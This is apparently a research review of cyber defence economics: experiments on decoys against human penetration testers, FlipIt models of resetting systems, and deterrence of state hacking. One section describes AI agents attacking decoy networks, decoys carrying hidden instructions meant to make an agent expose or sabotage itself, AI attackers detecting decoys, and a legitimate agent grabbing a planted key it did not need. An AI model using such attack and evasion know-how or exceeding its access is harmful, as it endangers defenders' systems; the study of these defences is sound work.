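| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
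| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits each tester reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines per tester | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys clearly reduced the number of successful exploits. They may also have reduced theft, since 13 of the 63 testers without decoys copied valuable files, compared with 6 of the 60 with decoys. The difference in theft narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

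Testers who faced decoys wasted much of their effort. When they named a particular machine in a command, it was a decoy 52 percent of the time. Half the machines on those networks were decoys, so the testers did about as well as if they had chosen targets at random. Warned testers took an average of 175 minutes to aim Metasploit, a common attack tool, at their first real machine, compared with 129 minutes for the others, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

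The decoys worked even better as alarms. Every tester who faced them set one off before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Warned testers set one off sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because many went looking for the deception. A defender who responded to the first alarm could have stopped all these testers early, but the experiment had no live defenders.

The effect on confidence was more mixed. Testers who faced decoys reported more confusion. Among those who had no warning, self-doubt tended to be highest in the testers who least suspected deception, perhaps because they blamed their own skills for the failed attacks. Testers who had both decoys and a warning made the least progress, yet only 24 percent of them described their day mainly as a failure, slightly fewer than the 27 percent in the group with neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest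 that the warning gave them an excuse. Intruders who can blame deception for their failures may therefore be less discouraged than defenders hope.

The setting limits how far these results apply to real attacks. The testers had one day per network, whereas more than half normally spend a week or more on a job. They worked alone, faced no punishment and attacked a network without real users. The researchers also made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, so some of the weaker effects may be due to chance. But the decoys were simple, and commercial products that let an intruder appear to break in might waste more time.

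*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues), a smaller experiment, got similar results with a different kind of deception. It altered the output a computer returned when an intruder typed certain commands. Fewer participants completed a theft task, and those who did took longer.

### Using attackers' biases against them

ReSCIND, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, investigates which mental habits make attackers waste effort. It began in 2023, is due to last 45 months, and has run more than 20 studies with human participants, according to IARPA.

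*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 61 people attacked a simulated small business over two days. Some versions of the network contained "triggers", each designed to exploit a particular bias. One was a note offering credentials that might provide a quick way in, alongside a slower but more reliable method. The note was meant to exploit loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by making the slower method feel like lost time. Another trigger was a set of accounts that looked like administrators' accounts but had no special powers.

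Participants without triggers got further into the network, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. In the later rounds, those without triggers aimed 68 percent of their commands at machines on the route to the target, compared with 50 percent for those with triggers. The triggers also led to more security alerts on one early machine.

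These results show that the planted material distracted people, but they don't show that it worked by exploiting their biases. The control network had no planted material, so ordinary decoys might have worked just as well. The groups also took part months apart.

Other results are mixed. Charles River Analytics, a ReSCIND contractor, reports that its most effective studies used loss aversion and representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists 34 participants for each of two such studies. But *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, a 2025 experiment with 17 hacking-contest players, found that loss aversion had no notable effect on whether they continued a task. Satisfaction of search, the tendency to look less carefully after finding one thing, did lower their performance. The studies are too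 small and too different to show which biases a defender should rely on.

### AI agents and decoys

An AI agent that has found a way in doesn't need to explore. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small AI model access to a mock database that leaked a real key, with decoys nearby. In each of two sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and copied the records in six requests.

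Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 for each of three versions of the system. The model stole the records in every session when the leak was open and in none when it was closed. When a fake key replaced the real one, the model also stole nothing, and in 19 of the 20 sessions it used the fake key and lost its access. The fake key therefore added detection but no measurable prevention beyond that achieved by closing the leak.

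More elaborate decoys can keep an agent occupied. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which leaves clues that lead an agent to an imitation machine run by a language model. On 15 hacking tasks, with three attempts at each, no agent exploited the real system. Other decoys contain hidden instructions meant to make the agent reveal or sabotage itself, but *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

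Decoys can therefore work on AI agents too, especially when the agent has to pass them to reach its goal. It is less clear whether programs have any equivalent of confusion and self-doubt, and these tests did not measure one. Wasted time also matters less to an AI attacker. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers against eight decoys and 12 real machines. An attacker with no rule for stopping spent about 50 cents on each decoy it entered. A human expert's wasted day costs far more, so decoys are probably more useful against AI agents for alerting defenders than for causing delay.

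That alarm is also less reliable if a company uses AI agents for ordinary work because, unlike most employees, an agent may try anything that looks useful. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose the planted one, and the system cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as suspending access for 15 minutes.

### Whether burdens multiply

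A defender can use several kinds of sludge at once. Singh, Roy and Pushkala argue in *Security Without Detection* that the combined burden on an attacker is greater than the sum of the separate burdens. Their system for small internet-connected devices makes each client solve a computational puzzle, mixes decoys with real data, delays repeated requests and pads its replies.

In the model, decoys slow an attacker more when each request is also delayed. If an attacker makes 10,000 requests and each waits eight seconds, the delays total about 22 hours. If decoys increase the number of requests by 30 percent, the delays total about 29 hours. Without the delays, the decoys would add only 3,000 quick requests.

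They tested the idea with password-guessing attacks on a network of 20 devices.

| Measure | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Puzzles alone | 8× |
| Decoys alone | 1.3× |
| Delays alone | 4× |
| Padding alone | 1.5× |
| Sum of the four | 15× |
| All four together, as measured | 32× |
| Product of the four | 62× |

The combination slowed the attack by more than the sum of the measures' separate effects, but by only about half as much as if those effects had fully multiplied. Measures can also overlap. An attacker who can solve a five-second puzzle during an eight-second delay loses eight seconds, not 13.

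The evidence for a large benefit in practice is weak. The defences slowed an attacker who adapted to them only 4.2-fold, though adapting took eight times the resources. The dollar figures are also unreliable. Singh and colleagues put the cost of the delays in their main example at $144, but 29 hours at their rate of $50 an hour is about $1,444. Even the corrected figure assumes that somebody's time is lost while a program waits. The reported effects on honest users, a delay of about 18 milliseconds and no false alarms, come from milder settings than those that produced the 32-fold slowdown. Singh and colleagues also say that their system will not deter states with effectively unlimited budgets.

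### Intruders who expect decoys

The main objection to relying on decoys is that capable intruders can learn to recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* cites an AI attacker that identified 97 percent of a set of openly available decoys when its instructions described what to look for, and 19 percent when they did not. Xie and colleagues gave their AI attacker tools for detecting decoys, which cut the money it wasted on each decoy it entered by more than 90 percent. Half of the decoys still passed the first screening. A check after entry caught all of them, but the test network's setup made them easy to recognise at that point.

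Defenders reply that having to check for decoys slows an intruder down. Suppose a network has 50 real machines and 50 decoys, and attacking each takes an hour. An intruder who cannot tell them apart needs 100 hours to try them all. If a ten-minute check identifies half of the decoys and never rejects a real machine, the intruder needs about 92 hours, including the checks. With a perfect check, the intruder still needs about 67 hours, a third more than if there were no decoys. This argument is weaker against software that can check a machine in seconds.

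Suspicion can also make an intruder avoid real targets. One Tularosa tester, who said that being told about deception "really screwed with my head", mistook several real machines for decoys. He was also the only tester who correctly identified any decoys.

The Tularosa study does not establish that a defender can save money by announcing decoys without installing any. Dykstra and colleagues cite it as showing that deception seems to work even if attackers merely believe it is there. Some testers did blame decoys that did not exist, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that the warning alone had no statistically significant effect on performance. They think a suspicious intruder would misread more on a real network, with its ordinary faults and oddities, which is plausible but needs testing.

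A state attacker can also watch a network for weeks and may notice that employees never use certain machines, which a tester with only one day could hardly notice. But the intruder has to stay hidden while watching. If the defender has a 5 percent chance of finding the intruder each month, the intruder has about a 14 percent chance of being found over three extra months of watching.

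## Resetting systems against hidden intruders

A defender can evict an intruder without detecting them. Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy or changing a password locks the intruder out, and they have to spend more resources to break in again. This could work even against a group like Volt Typhoon, which can stay hidden for years. But resets cost money and interrupt work, and the defender has to decide how often to do them without knowing whether anyone has broken in.

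The standard model of this decision is FlipIt, a game devised by researchers at MIT and RSA, a security company that had suffered a serious break-in in 2011.

### How the game works

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker both want to control one resource, such as a password, a computer or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time, at a fixed cost, but they learn who held the resource only when they move. A defender who resets a clean machine has therefore wasted a move, but could not have known that beforehand. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource, minus the average cost of their moves.

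Costs and gains are both measured in time in control. If a reset costs one hour, the defender would give up an hour of safe use to avoid it.

Suppose the defender resets a₀ times an hour at a cost of k₀ each, and the attacker attacks a₁ times an hour at a cost of k₁ each. Both move at regular intervals, starting at a random moment. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, at most one attack falls between two resets. It is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval, so the attacker keeps control for half of it on average, or 1/(2a₀) hours. The attacker's score is therefore

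**a₁/(2a₀) − k₁a₁ = a₁ × [1/(2a₀) − k₁]**

The bracket is what one attack earns minus what it costs. When a₀ exceeds 1/(2k₁), the bracket is negative, so the attacker does best by not attacking. Attacking more often than the defender resets does not help, because some attacks then hit a machine the attacker already controls.

If a reset uses up the value of one hour of control and an attack uses up the value of ten, the threshold is one reset every 20 hours. A defender committed to resetting slightly more often than that drives the attacker out. The resets use up about one hour in 20, so the defender keeps about 95 percent of the resource's value. This matches van Dijk and colleagues' general formula for a committed defender, 1 − k₀/(2k₁).

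Without the commitment, the defender keeps less. If the players choose their rates simultaneously, neither can gain at equilibrium by changing only their own rate. The defender resets every 20 hours and the attacker attacks every 200 hours. The attacker breaks even, while the defender loses 5 percent of the value to attacks and 5 percent to resets, which leaves 90 percent. The paper's formula for this equilibrium, 1 − k₀/k₁, gives the same result. The occasional attacks continue because a defender who expected none would stop resetting. A defender who announces a faster schedule and sticks to it avoids this problem.

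| Cost of an attack, if a reset costs 1 hour | Value kept in the equilibrium | Value kept by a committed defender | Committed defender resets about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 0% | 1.25% | 80 hours |
| 1 hour | 0% | 50% | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 50% | 75% | 4 hours |
| 10 hours | 90% | 95% | 20 hours |
| 20 hours | 95% | 97.5% | 40 hours |

Commitment is most valuable when an attack and a reset cost about the same. When an attack costs much less than a reset, the defender can keep almost nothing and has to tolerate the attacks.

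The same attack can belong in different rows for different attackers, because the table expresses an attack's cost as the hours of control needed to recover it. A criminal who earns $1,000 an hour from the machine needs ten hours to recover the cost of a $10,000 attack. A state that values access at $100,000 an hour needs six minutes. The defender who kept 95 percent of the value against the criminal would keep 1.25 percent against the state.

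### Attackers who learn the schedule

An attacker can often find out when a reset happened. For example, someone who tries a stolen password and fails knows that the owner has changed it. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker who learns, with each attack, when the defender last reset the system.

A fixed schedule is then a very poor defence unless the resets are frequent. If the defender resets every 20 hours, an attacker who learns the time of just one reset can predict all the others. By striking just after each one, the attacker gets almost 20 hours of control at a cost equal to ten hours of control. The defender holds the machine for almost no time but still pays for the resets, so the schedule that kept 95 percent of the value now produces a net loss of 5 percent. To drive this attacker out, the defender must reset more often than every ten hours, so that control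 for a full interval is worth less than an attack costs, which keeps 90 percent of the value.

If resets come at random times, the attacker cannot predict the next one. In the version that van Dijk and colleagues analyse, the chance of a reset in the next hour is always the same, however long ago the last one was. If such resets come every 20 hours on average, the attacker's best response is to attack about every 34 hours. The attacker then holds the machine about 48 percent of the time, and the defender scores about 47 percent instead of minus 5 percent. Driving the attacker out completely still takes a reset every ten hours on average and gives the defender a score of 90 percent, the same as the fast fixed schedule. Randomness is therefore most useful to a defender who cannot reset that often.

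Adding a fixed wait before each random delay works even better. In simulations where an attack cost four times as much as a reset, this raised the defender's score from 75 to 86 percent. Both sides move less often, because neither gains by moving during the wait.

These results assume that the attacker must pay for a whole attack to learn about a reset. An attacker who notices the loss of access at once can return immediately, however random the resets are. With resets every 20 hours on average, that attacker again gets 20 hours of access for the price of ten. Checking for access may be risky, though. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues point out in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that each attempt to use an old password may appear in the logs and prompt an investigation.

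### Passwords and keys

Bowers and colleagues used the model to criticise the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days. They assumed that an email account is worth $2 a day to both sides and that a password change costs $17, the average cost of a help-desk call in a 2004 case study. Stolen email passwords sold for $4 to $30 in 2008. If the attacker knows the 90-day schedule, the owner controls the account almost none of the time. Random changes do better:

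| Price of a stolen password | Best average time between changes | Attacker's response | Owner's net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | Attacks every 35 days | $0.06 |
| $18 | 66 days | Attacks every 42 days | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | Stops attacking | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | Stops attacking | $0.87 |

At $20, driving the attacker out becomes worthwhile, so the best interval drops from about two months to ten days. But the owner then spends $1.70 of the account's $2 a day on changing the password, and few employees would put up with changing it that often. The new password also has to be one the attacker cannot guess. Someone who knows that the old one was "Summer25" will probably try "Summer26". These figures support raising the attacker's cost, for example by requiring a second code at login, more than they support changing passwords more often.

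Cryptographic keys suit the model better because software can change them and nobody has to remember them. In another example from Bowers and colleagues, a company has 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents, and replacing a key costs $1. Stealing all of them costs an attacker $10,000. Each key is worth $4 a year to the attacker and $200 a year to the company. The stolen keys bring in $40,000 a year, so the attacker needs three months to recover the cost. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than that, the attack loses money. Replacing them at that rate costs about $4 per key a year and protects $200 of value. If the attacker cannot learn when the company changes its keys, replacing them every six months is enough.

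Detection lowers the cost of resets because the company can do them less often. Suppose each stolen key has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the theft, and the theft is worthless once discovered. An attacker who takes all 10,000 keys then has only a 37 percent chance of profiting, so the company can wait 248 days between changes instead of three months.

The result depends heavily on the attacker valuing the documents at a fiftieth of what the company does. If a state valued each key at $100 a year, it would recover the cost of the attack in less than four days. The company would then have to replace its keys about 100 times a year, which would cost $100 a year per key, half the value each key protects. If the state valued each key at $200 a year, the replacements would cost as much as the loss they prevent.

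### Rebuilding machines

Bowers and colleagues see virtual machines, computers that exist as software on a larger one, as a way to make resets faster. Restoring one from a clean copy takes a couple of minutes, while a physical machine must be wiped and fully reinstalled. Suppose an attack takes resources worth ten hours of control, and the defender resets every 20 hours. The defender keeps 80 percent of the system's value if each rebuild takes it out of use for four hours, and 99.5 percent if the rebuild takes six minutes.

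The defender can also raise the attacker's cost. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting a secret across several servers so that an attacker has to control all of them to reconstruct it. If this doubles the cost of an attack, the defender needs only half as many resets.

However, an attack may cost much less the second time. FlipIt assumes that every move costs the attacker the same, but an intruder who came in through a zero-day can use it again after the rebuild, and RAND found that such exploits last 6.9 years on average. The intruder also knows the network already. If getting back in costs only as much as half an hour of control is worth, the defender has to reset every hour to drive the attacker out. If each reset costs as much as an hour of control is worth, this uses up the machine's entire value. A rebuild is therefore worth much more if the defender also changes the passwords and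 closes the hole the intruder used, though closing the hole may be impossible if nobody has found it.

The basic model also assumes that every reset works. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a version in which some resets fail. Failures are likely in practice because some backdoors survive clean-ups and a search can miss others. If half of all resets fail, an intruder stays for an average of one and a half reset intervals instead of half an interval. The defender in the ten-hour example then has to reset about every 6.7 hours instead of every 20, and keeps 85 percent of the value instead of 95 percent.

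### Several machines

Most networks have more than one machine to reset. In *FlipThem*, Laszka, Horvath and colleagues extend the game to several resources and find that the best timing depends on how many the attacker needs.

Suppose the defender resets each of three servers once a day on average, and the attacker attacks each once a day on average, all at random times.

| What the attacker needs | How the attacker moves | Attacker's share of time if the defender resets separately | Attacker's share of time if the defender resets together |
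|---|---|---|---|
| All three servers | Attacks all three at once | 25% | 50% |
| Any one server | Attacks each separately | 87.5% | 75% |

If the attacker needs to control all three systems, as when a secret is split across them, the defender should reset them at different times, since each reset breaks the attacker's control. If controlling one is enough, the defender should reset them together. An ordinary office network is often closer to the second case, because an intruder on one uncleaned machine can use it to retake the rest. A company that rebuilds its computers one at a time may therefore never get rid of the intruder.

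Laszka and colleagues also show that random resets do worse than regular ones when the attacker cannot learn the schedule. In one example with two resources, the defender's best score was 0.62 with regular resets and only 0.22 with random ones. A defender therefore has to judge how much the attacker can see before choosing between regular and random resets.

Budgets also restrict the choice. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) adds an explicit limit on how much the attacker and defender can each spend. A company may be unable to afford to drive the attacker out this year, even if that would be the cheapest policy in the long run.

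### Insiders and players who learn

A reset does little to stop an insider, because employees get their access back afterwards, whether or not they are honest. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who steals or leaks part of what the defender controls. The insider may be a thief, someone the attacker pays, or a careless employee who unknowingly helps the attacker.

When an attack costs ten times as much as a reset and there is no insider, the defender keeps 90 percent of the resource's value in equilibrium. If the attacker pays an insider who leaks a fifth of the resource, the defender keeps 70 percent. The defender still resets every 20 hours, but the attacker attacks every 160 hours instead of every 200, because the defender has less reason to protect a leaking resource. If the insider leaks nine-tenths, the defender gets nothing.

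Jiao and colleagues also found that a defender facing a thief can sometimes do better when resets are more expensive. When resets are cheap, the defender holds the resource more of the time, which leaves more for the thief to take and can make stealing worthwhile. This is probably a poor reason to keep resets expensive, because the effect depends on the thief's costs falling within a narrow range.

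Other researchers have replaced fixed schedules with software that learns when to move. *QFlip* (2019) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) describe players that improve by trial and error, but a player trained for a long time against one opponent may do badly against another. In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) therefore trained defenders against a growing collection of attackers. These defenders scored 32 on average against opponents missing from the training, compared with 14 for defenders trained by a simpler method. They scored 31 against the opponents used in training, while the best hand-written strategy scored 13.8. All these results come from a simulated game, so they do not show how well such a defender would schedule resets in a real network.

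Cadet and colleagues also let players check who holds a resource without seizing it, as a defender does by reading the logs. If a check cost a tenth as much as a reset and never missed an intruder, the defender in the ten-hour example could check every 20 hours and reset only when necessary, driving the attacker out for 0.5 percent of the value instead of 5 percent. But checks miss some intruders, and blind resets are most useful against those.

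### How people play

People can learn to play FlipIt reasonably well, at least against a simple opponent. Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, recruited 310 Americans online to play six 20-second rounds against a computer. The computer moved at regular intervals of one to five seconds, and each move forfeited the equivalent of one second of control. Players earned an average bonus of 58 cents, compared with the 50 cents they would have earned by tying every paid round.

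Players generally did better in later rounds, although older players improved less. Information about the computer's schedule usually helped too. Players who knew only that the computer moved at regular intervals earned about 1.5 cents more per round than those who knew nothing about its schedule, when the average was about 11 cents. Players who also knew the interval and the time of the first move had about the same advantage overall but improved the most from round to round.

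The best strategy was to move just after the computer did, which is how an attacker exploits a fixed schedule of resets. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can take advantage of a predictable defender than that they can defend well. Defenders also have a harder task than the players did. They may reset a system four times a year, rarely learn whether anyone was inside, and face opponents who change their behaviour. Grossklags and Reitter (2014) used the game in two online experiments on quick decisions, whereas a company has months to plan its next reset.

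### Copied secrets

A reset ends the attacker's control but cannot undo the copying of data. In FlipIt, the attacker gains something for each hour of control until the defender resets. This is realistic for an intruder who sends spam from a hijacked machine, reads new email every day or waits inside a power grid for a crisis. Van Dijk and colleagues restrict FlipIt to attackers who want persistent control, which excludes those with a one-time goal, such as copying one document or the weights of an AI model.

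A reset helps more after a theft when the stolen information loses its value quickly. In the example of the 10,000 keys, employees keep changing the documents, so an attacker who loses access is soon left with old versions. But if the attacker has already decrypted a design that stays useful for ten years, or has a copy of the encrypted file and the old key, new keys do not protect it.

Resets can still interrupt a theft. Suppose a spy needs five hours inside to find and copy a file, and the defender resets every 20 hours. If the spy arrives at a random time, the chance of an interruption is 25 percent. The spy then needs 1.33 attempts on average, which raises the expected cost of the theft by only a third. A spy who knows the schedule can start just after a reset and avoid interruption.

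Resets work much better if copying is slow. If the defender limits outgoing transfers so that the copy takes 100 hours, a spy who returns immediately after each reset needs five break-ins, and one who arrives at random times needs about ten. The state attacker in the first example of the attack condition wants a secret worth $1 billion and pays $200 million on average for each successful break-in, so five would use up the whole gain. This works only if getting back in costs as much as the first break-in and the spy has no faster way to take the file out.

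## Deterrence by denial and by punishment

In deterrence, the defender tries to convince an attacker in advance that an attack won't be worth it. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, a study of military strategy in the nuclear age, distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack will fail or take too many resources. For example, a spy who expects to need five break-ins to copy one file may decide not to start.

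### What the attacker has to believe

In the attack condition, pG > C + qF, denial lowers p or raises C, and punishment raises qF. The state in the first example expects to gain $100 million from an attack that costs $20 million, so punishment alone will deter it only if the expected penalty is more than $80 million.

All of these quantities are the attacker's own estimates. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, quotes Snyder's remark that deterrence depends on the "total cost-gain expectations of the party to be deterred". Suppose a company secretly installs a defence that cuts the state's chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent. The state still believes that its chance is 10 percent, so it spends $20 million on an attack that is now worth only $10 million on average. The defence will probably defeat the attack, but the company still runs a 1 percent risk of losing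 its secret each time the state tries. If the state had known about the defence, it would have been deterred. Conversely, a bluff can deter an attacker who wrongly believes that a weak defence is strong.

Publicising how a defence works lets attackers practise against it. A defender can sometimes reveal that a defence exists without revealing where it is, as with hidden trackers in cars. A defence kept entirely secret still protects its owner, but a secret threat of punishment neither deters the attack, because the attacker doesn't know about it, nor prevents the harm, because the punishment comes afterwards.

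### Finding someone to punish

William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus usually doesn't. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is difficult because attackers can send their traffic through servers in several countries, hire criminals to act for them or plant clues that point to somebody else. Even when investigators find the machine that launched the attack, they may not know who was using it or on whose orders. Nye cites the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

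A government can only punish an attacker it has identified, so q is at most the chance of attribution. Suppose the victim's government has a 60 percent chance of identifying the state and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of punishing it. Then q is 12 percent, and the penalty must exceed about $667 million to deter the state. Perfect attribution would lower that threshold to $400 million. If the government instead always punished the states it identified, the threshold would fall to about $133 million.

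Uncertain attribution also means that one state's attacks can encourage another's. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who must decide whom to blame. Suppose the clues from an attack fit two states equally well, and each carries out five such attacks a year. Each then has a 50 percent chance of being responsible for any particular attack. If one state increases its attacks to 15 a year, the chance that the other is responsible falls to 25 percent. The other state is then less likely to be blamed, so it can attack more often too. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga says that China or even France could hack the United States if Americans had come to expect attacks from Russia.

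Attribution has improved, however. Egloff and Smeets point out in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have traced much of the significant activity to somebody. Governments can combine technical clues with information from spies and intercepted messages. Nye notes that an attacker never knows how good the other side's intelligence is.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that attribution also gets easier as the stakes rise. An ambitious attack takes more people and preparation, so it leaves more clues, and fewer states are capable of it. The victim also has more reason to pay for a long investigation and to retaliate. Small attacks go unpunished mainly because nobody thinks they are worth the trouble. Lindsay concludes, in a line Nye quotes, that deterrence "works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". His argument is persuasive for an attack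 that shuts down a power grid, but less so for the theft of a valuable secret. A spy may take something worth a billion dollars without damaging anything, and an investigation cannot start until the owner notices.

Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that a victim can sometimes punish an attacker without identifying it. An attacker who uses a cyberattack to force a change of policy has to reveal what it wants, and the victim can retaliate against that interest. If an unidentified NATO country attacked Russia, for example, Russia could damage an interest that all NATO members share. Blagden accepts that such retaliation may harm innocent states and civilians. The threat of it does little to deter a spy who makes no demand, because dozens of states might want the same stolen engine design.

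Correctly identifying the attacker may not be enough to justify a response. In *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, Sakellariadis observes that governments also need time to establish what an attack was for and what it did. The same malware can be used to prepare for spying or for sabotage, and a government that would go to great lengths to punish sabotage may tolerate spying.

### Making the threat believable

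The United States was far more powerful than North Korea and identified it as the source of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, but had failed to deter the attack. Blagden lists similar failures against Iran, including the 2013 attack on the Sands Casino. He considers these cases weak evidence against deterrence because the damage was fairly low, and a government's resolve to punish grows with the harm it suffers. However, they show that attribution was not the only obstacle to deterrence.

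Governments have several reasons not to punish. In the Stimson Center report *Beyond Denial*, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) explain that states avoid harsh penalties for espionage because they spy too and do not want the same treatment. A government may also need the attacker's cooperation on something more important. In Southeast Asia, some states prefer to complain privately. Nye reports that some companies are also reluctant, because they fear reprisals and calculate that it is cheaper to put up with the theft.

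Retaliation can also escalate a conflict. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, both sceptics of cyber deterrence, argued that the United States should hesitate to start a large cyber conflict because it depends heavily on its networks. An attacker who believes this will take American threats less seriously.

If a threat to retaliate with a cyberweapon is specific enough to be convincing, the target may find and fix the flaw that the weapon relies on. Revealing evidence about the culprit can be just as damaging. After the Sony attack, many technical experts doubted that North Korea was responsible. A press leak suggesting that American spies had access to North Korean networks reduced the doubts, but it also exposed a sensitive source.

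The usual reply is that a government can answer a cyberattack by other means. Martin Libicki of RAND describes a ladder of responses that runs from diplomatic protest through economic sanctions and cyberattack to physical and finally nuclear force. Sanctions reveal no exploits, although they can hurt the country that imposes them. Nye also mentions that a victim can punish an attacker without identifying them, by publishing the attacker's code so that everyone can block it. If the code used a zero-day that cost $3 million, the attacker loses whatever use remained in it.

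Strategists disagree about how clearly a government should say which attacks it will punish. Siebens and Pytlak think vague threats encourage attackers to probe until something provokes a response. Defenders of ambiguity answer that a precise limit shows attackers how much they can do safely. If a government announced sanctions for every theft worth more than $100 million, it would in effect permit thefts of $90 million. But a government that never says what it wants to prevent cannot expect others to guess, and Siebens and Pytlak warn that a policy of deterring "everything" is almost certain to fail.

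### Reasons to hold back besides fear and failure

Nye thinks that the debate has borrowed too much from nuclear strategy, where a single failure would be a catastrophe. He sees deterring cyberattacks as more like deterring crime, which governments reduce but do not eliminate. He adds entanglement and norms to Snyder's two mechanisms, denial and punishment. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, usually because the two economies depend on each other. Norms are shared rules, and a state that breaks them damages its reputation. The third column below shows the four mechanisms in terms of the attack condition.

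| Mechanism | Why the attacker holds back | Effect | Whom Nye expects it to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Somebody may retaliate | Raises qF | States and criminals |
| Denial | The attack will probably fail or cost too much | Lowers p or raises C | Criminals and small states, but not the most capable states |
| Entanglement | Harm to the victim also harms the attacker | Lowers G | Major states such as China, but much less North Korea |
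| Norms | Breaking a rule costs the attacker its good name | Raises qF | Major states and some other groups |

Denial and entanglement work even if nobody identifies the attacker, while norms need at least some attribution. In an example of entanglement from 2009, the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would be very expensive for China, and the government sided with the bank.

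Entanglement probably restrains sabotage more than theft. An attack on the American power grid would damage an economy that China trades with, but copying one company's designs would not noticeably reduce that trade. Norms also do less to prevent theft. Nye thinks states cannot agree to ban particular programs, because the same code may be a weapon or a tool, so he favours bans on attacking certain targets, such as civilian power systems in peacetime. Such a ban leaves states free to spy. The main attempt to set a rule against theft was an agreement between the United States and China, which followed a series of American threats.

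### Indictments and the 2015 agreement

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged foreign officials over commercial espionage. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions against people and organisations involved in serious cyberattacks. That summer, news outlets reported that his administration was preparing to use the sanctions against Chinese companies.

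On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping, China's president, announced a deal under which neither country would hack companies to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone who did. The two sides also promised to help with each other's investigations and to set up a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China had previously refused to distinguish commercial espionage from other spying, so the promise changed its stated policy.

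The best-known evidence on what China then did comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 were against American organisations, and the other 80 were spread over 25 countries. The table shows how many intrusions were active at different times. Its figures are FireEye's, as reported by The Christian Science Monitor, FCW and Goldsmith's *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016).

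| Date | What was happening | Intrusions active in a month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | A public report linked a hacking group to the Chinese army | 60 |
| April 2014 | The month before the US indictments | More than 70 |
| From autumn 2015 | The period after the agreement | Fewer than 10 |
| May 2016 | Eight months after the agreement | Fewer than 5 |

Most of the decline happened before the agreement. FireEye says it began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. It noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China may have wanted to avoid embarrassment during the summit. A post on Lawfare gives the agreement more credit, describing a steady decline before it and a rapid one afterwards, although the level was already low by then.

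The timing fits the indictments better. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, stressed the indictments when he discussed the decline. Nye also thinks that public shaming and the threat of sanctions changed Chinese behaviour. Yet Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the agreement, points out that the penalties America imposed and threatened were small.

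Goldsmith's explanation is that the exposure helped Xi. Since taking power in late 2012, Xi had been bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves. Some of the hacking was probably private business on government time. By naming units and officers, the United States told Xi what his people were doing and gave him a reason to stop it. On this account, the two governments were in effect cooperating, and similar indictments would achieve little against a government that already knew about the theft and approved of it.

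FireEye's data support Goldsmith in one respect. They show an overall decline in intrusions against organisations in the United States and 25 other countries, most of which had not threatened China. American threats should mainly protect American companies, whereas a reform inside China would reduce attacks everywhere. However, FireEye did not publish separate trends for the United States and the other countries, and Chinese officials may have expected those countries to follow the American example.

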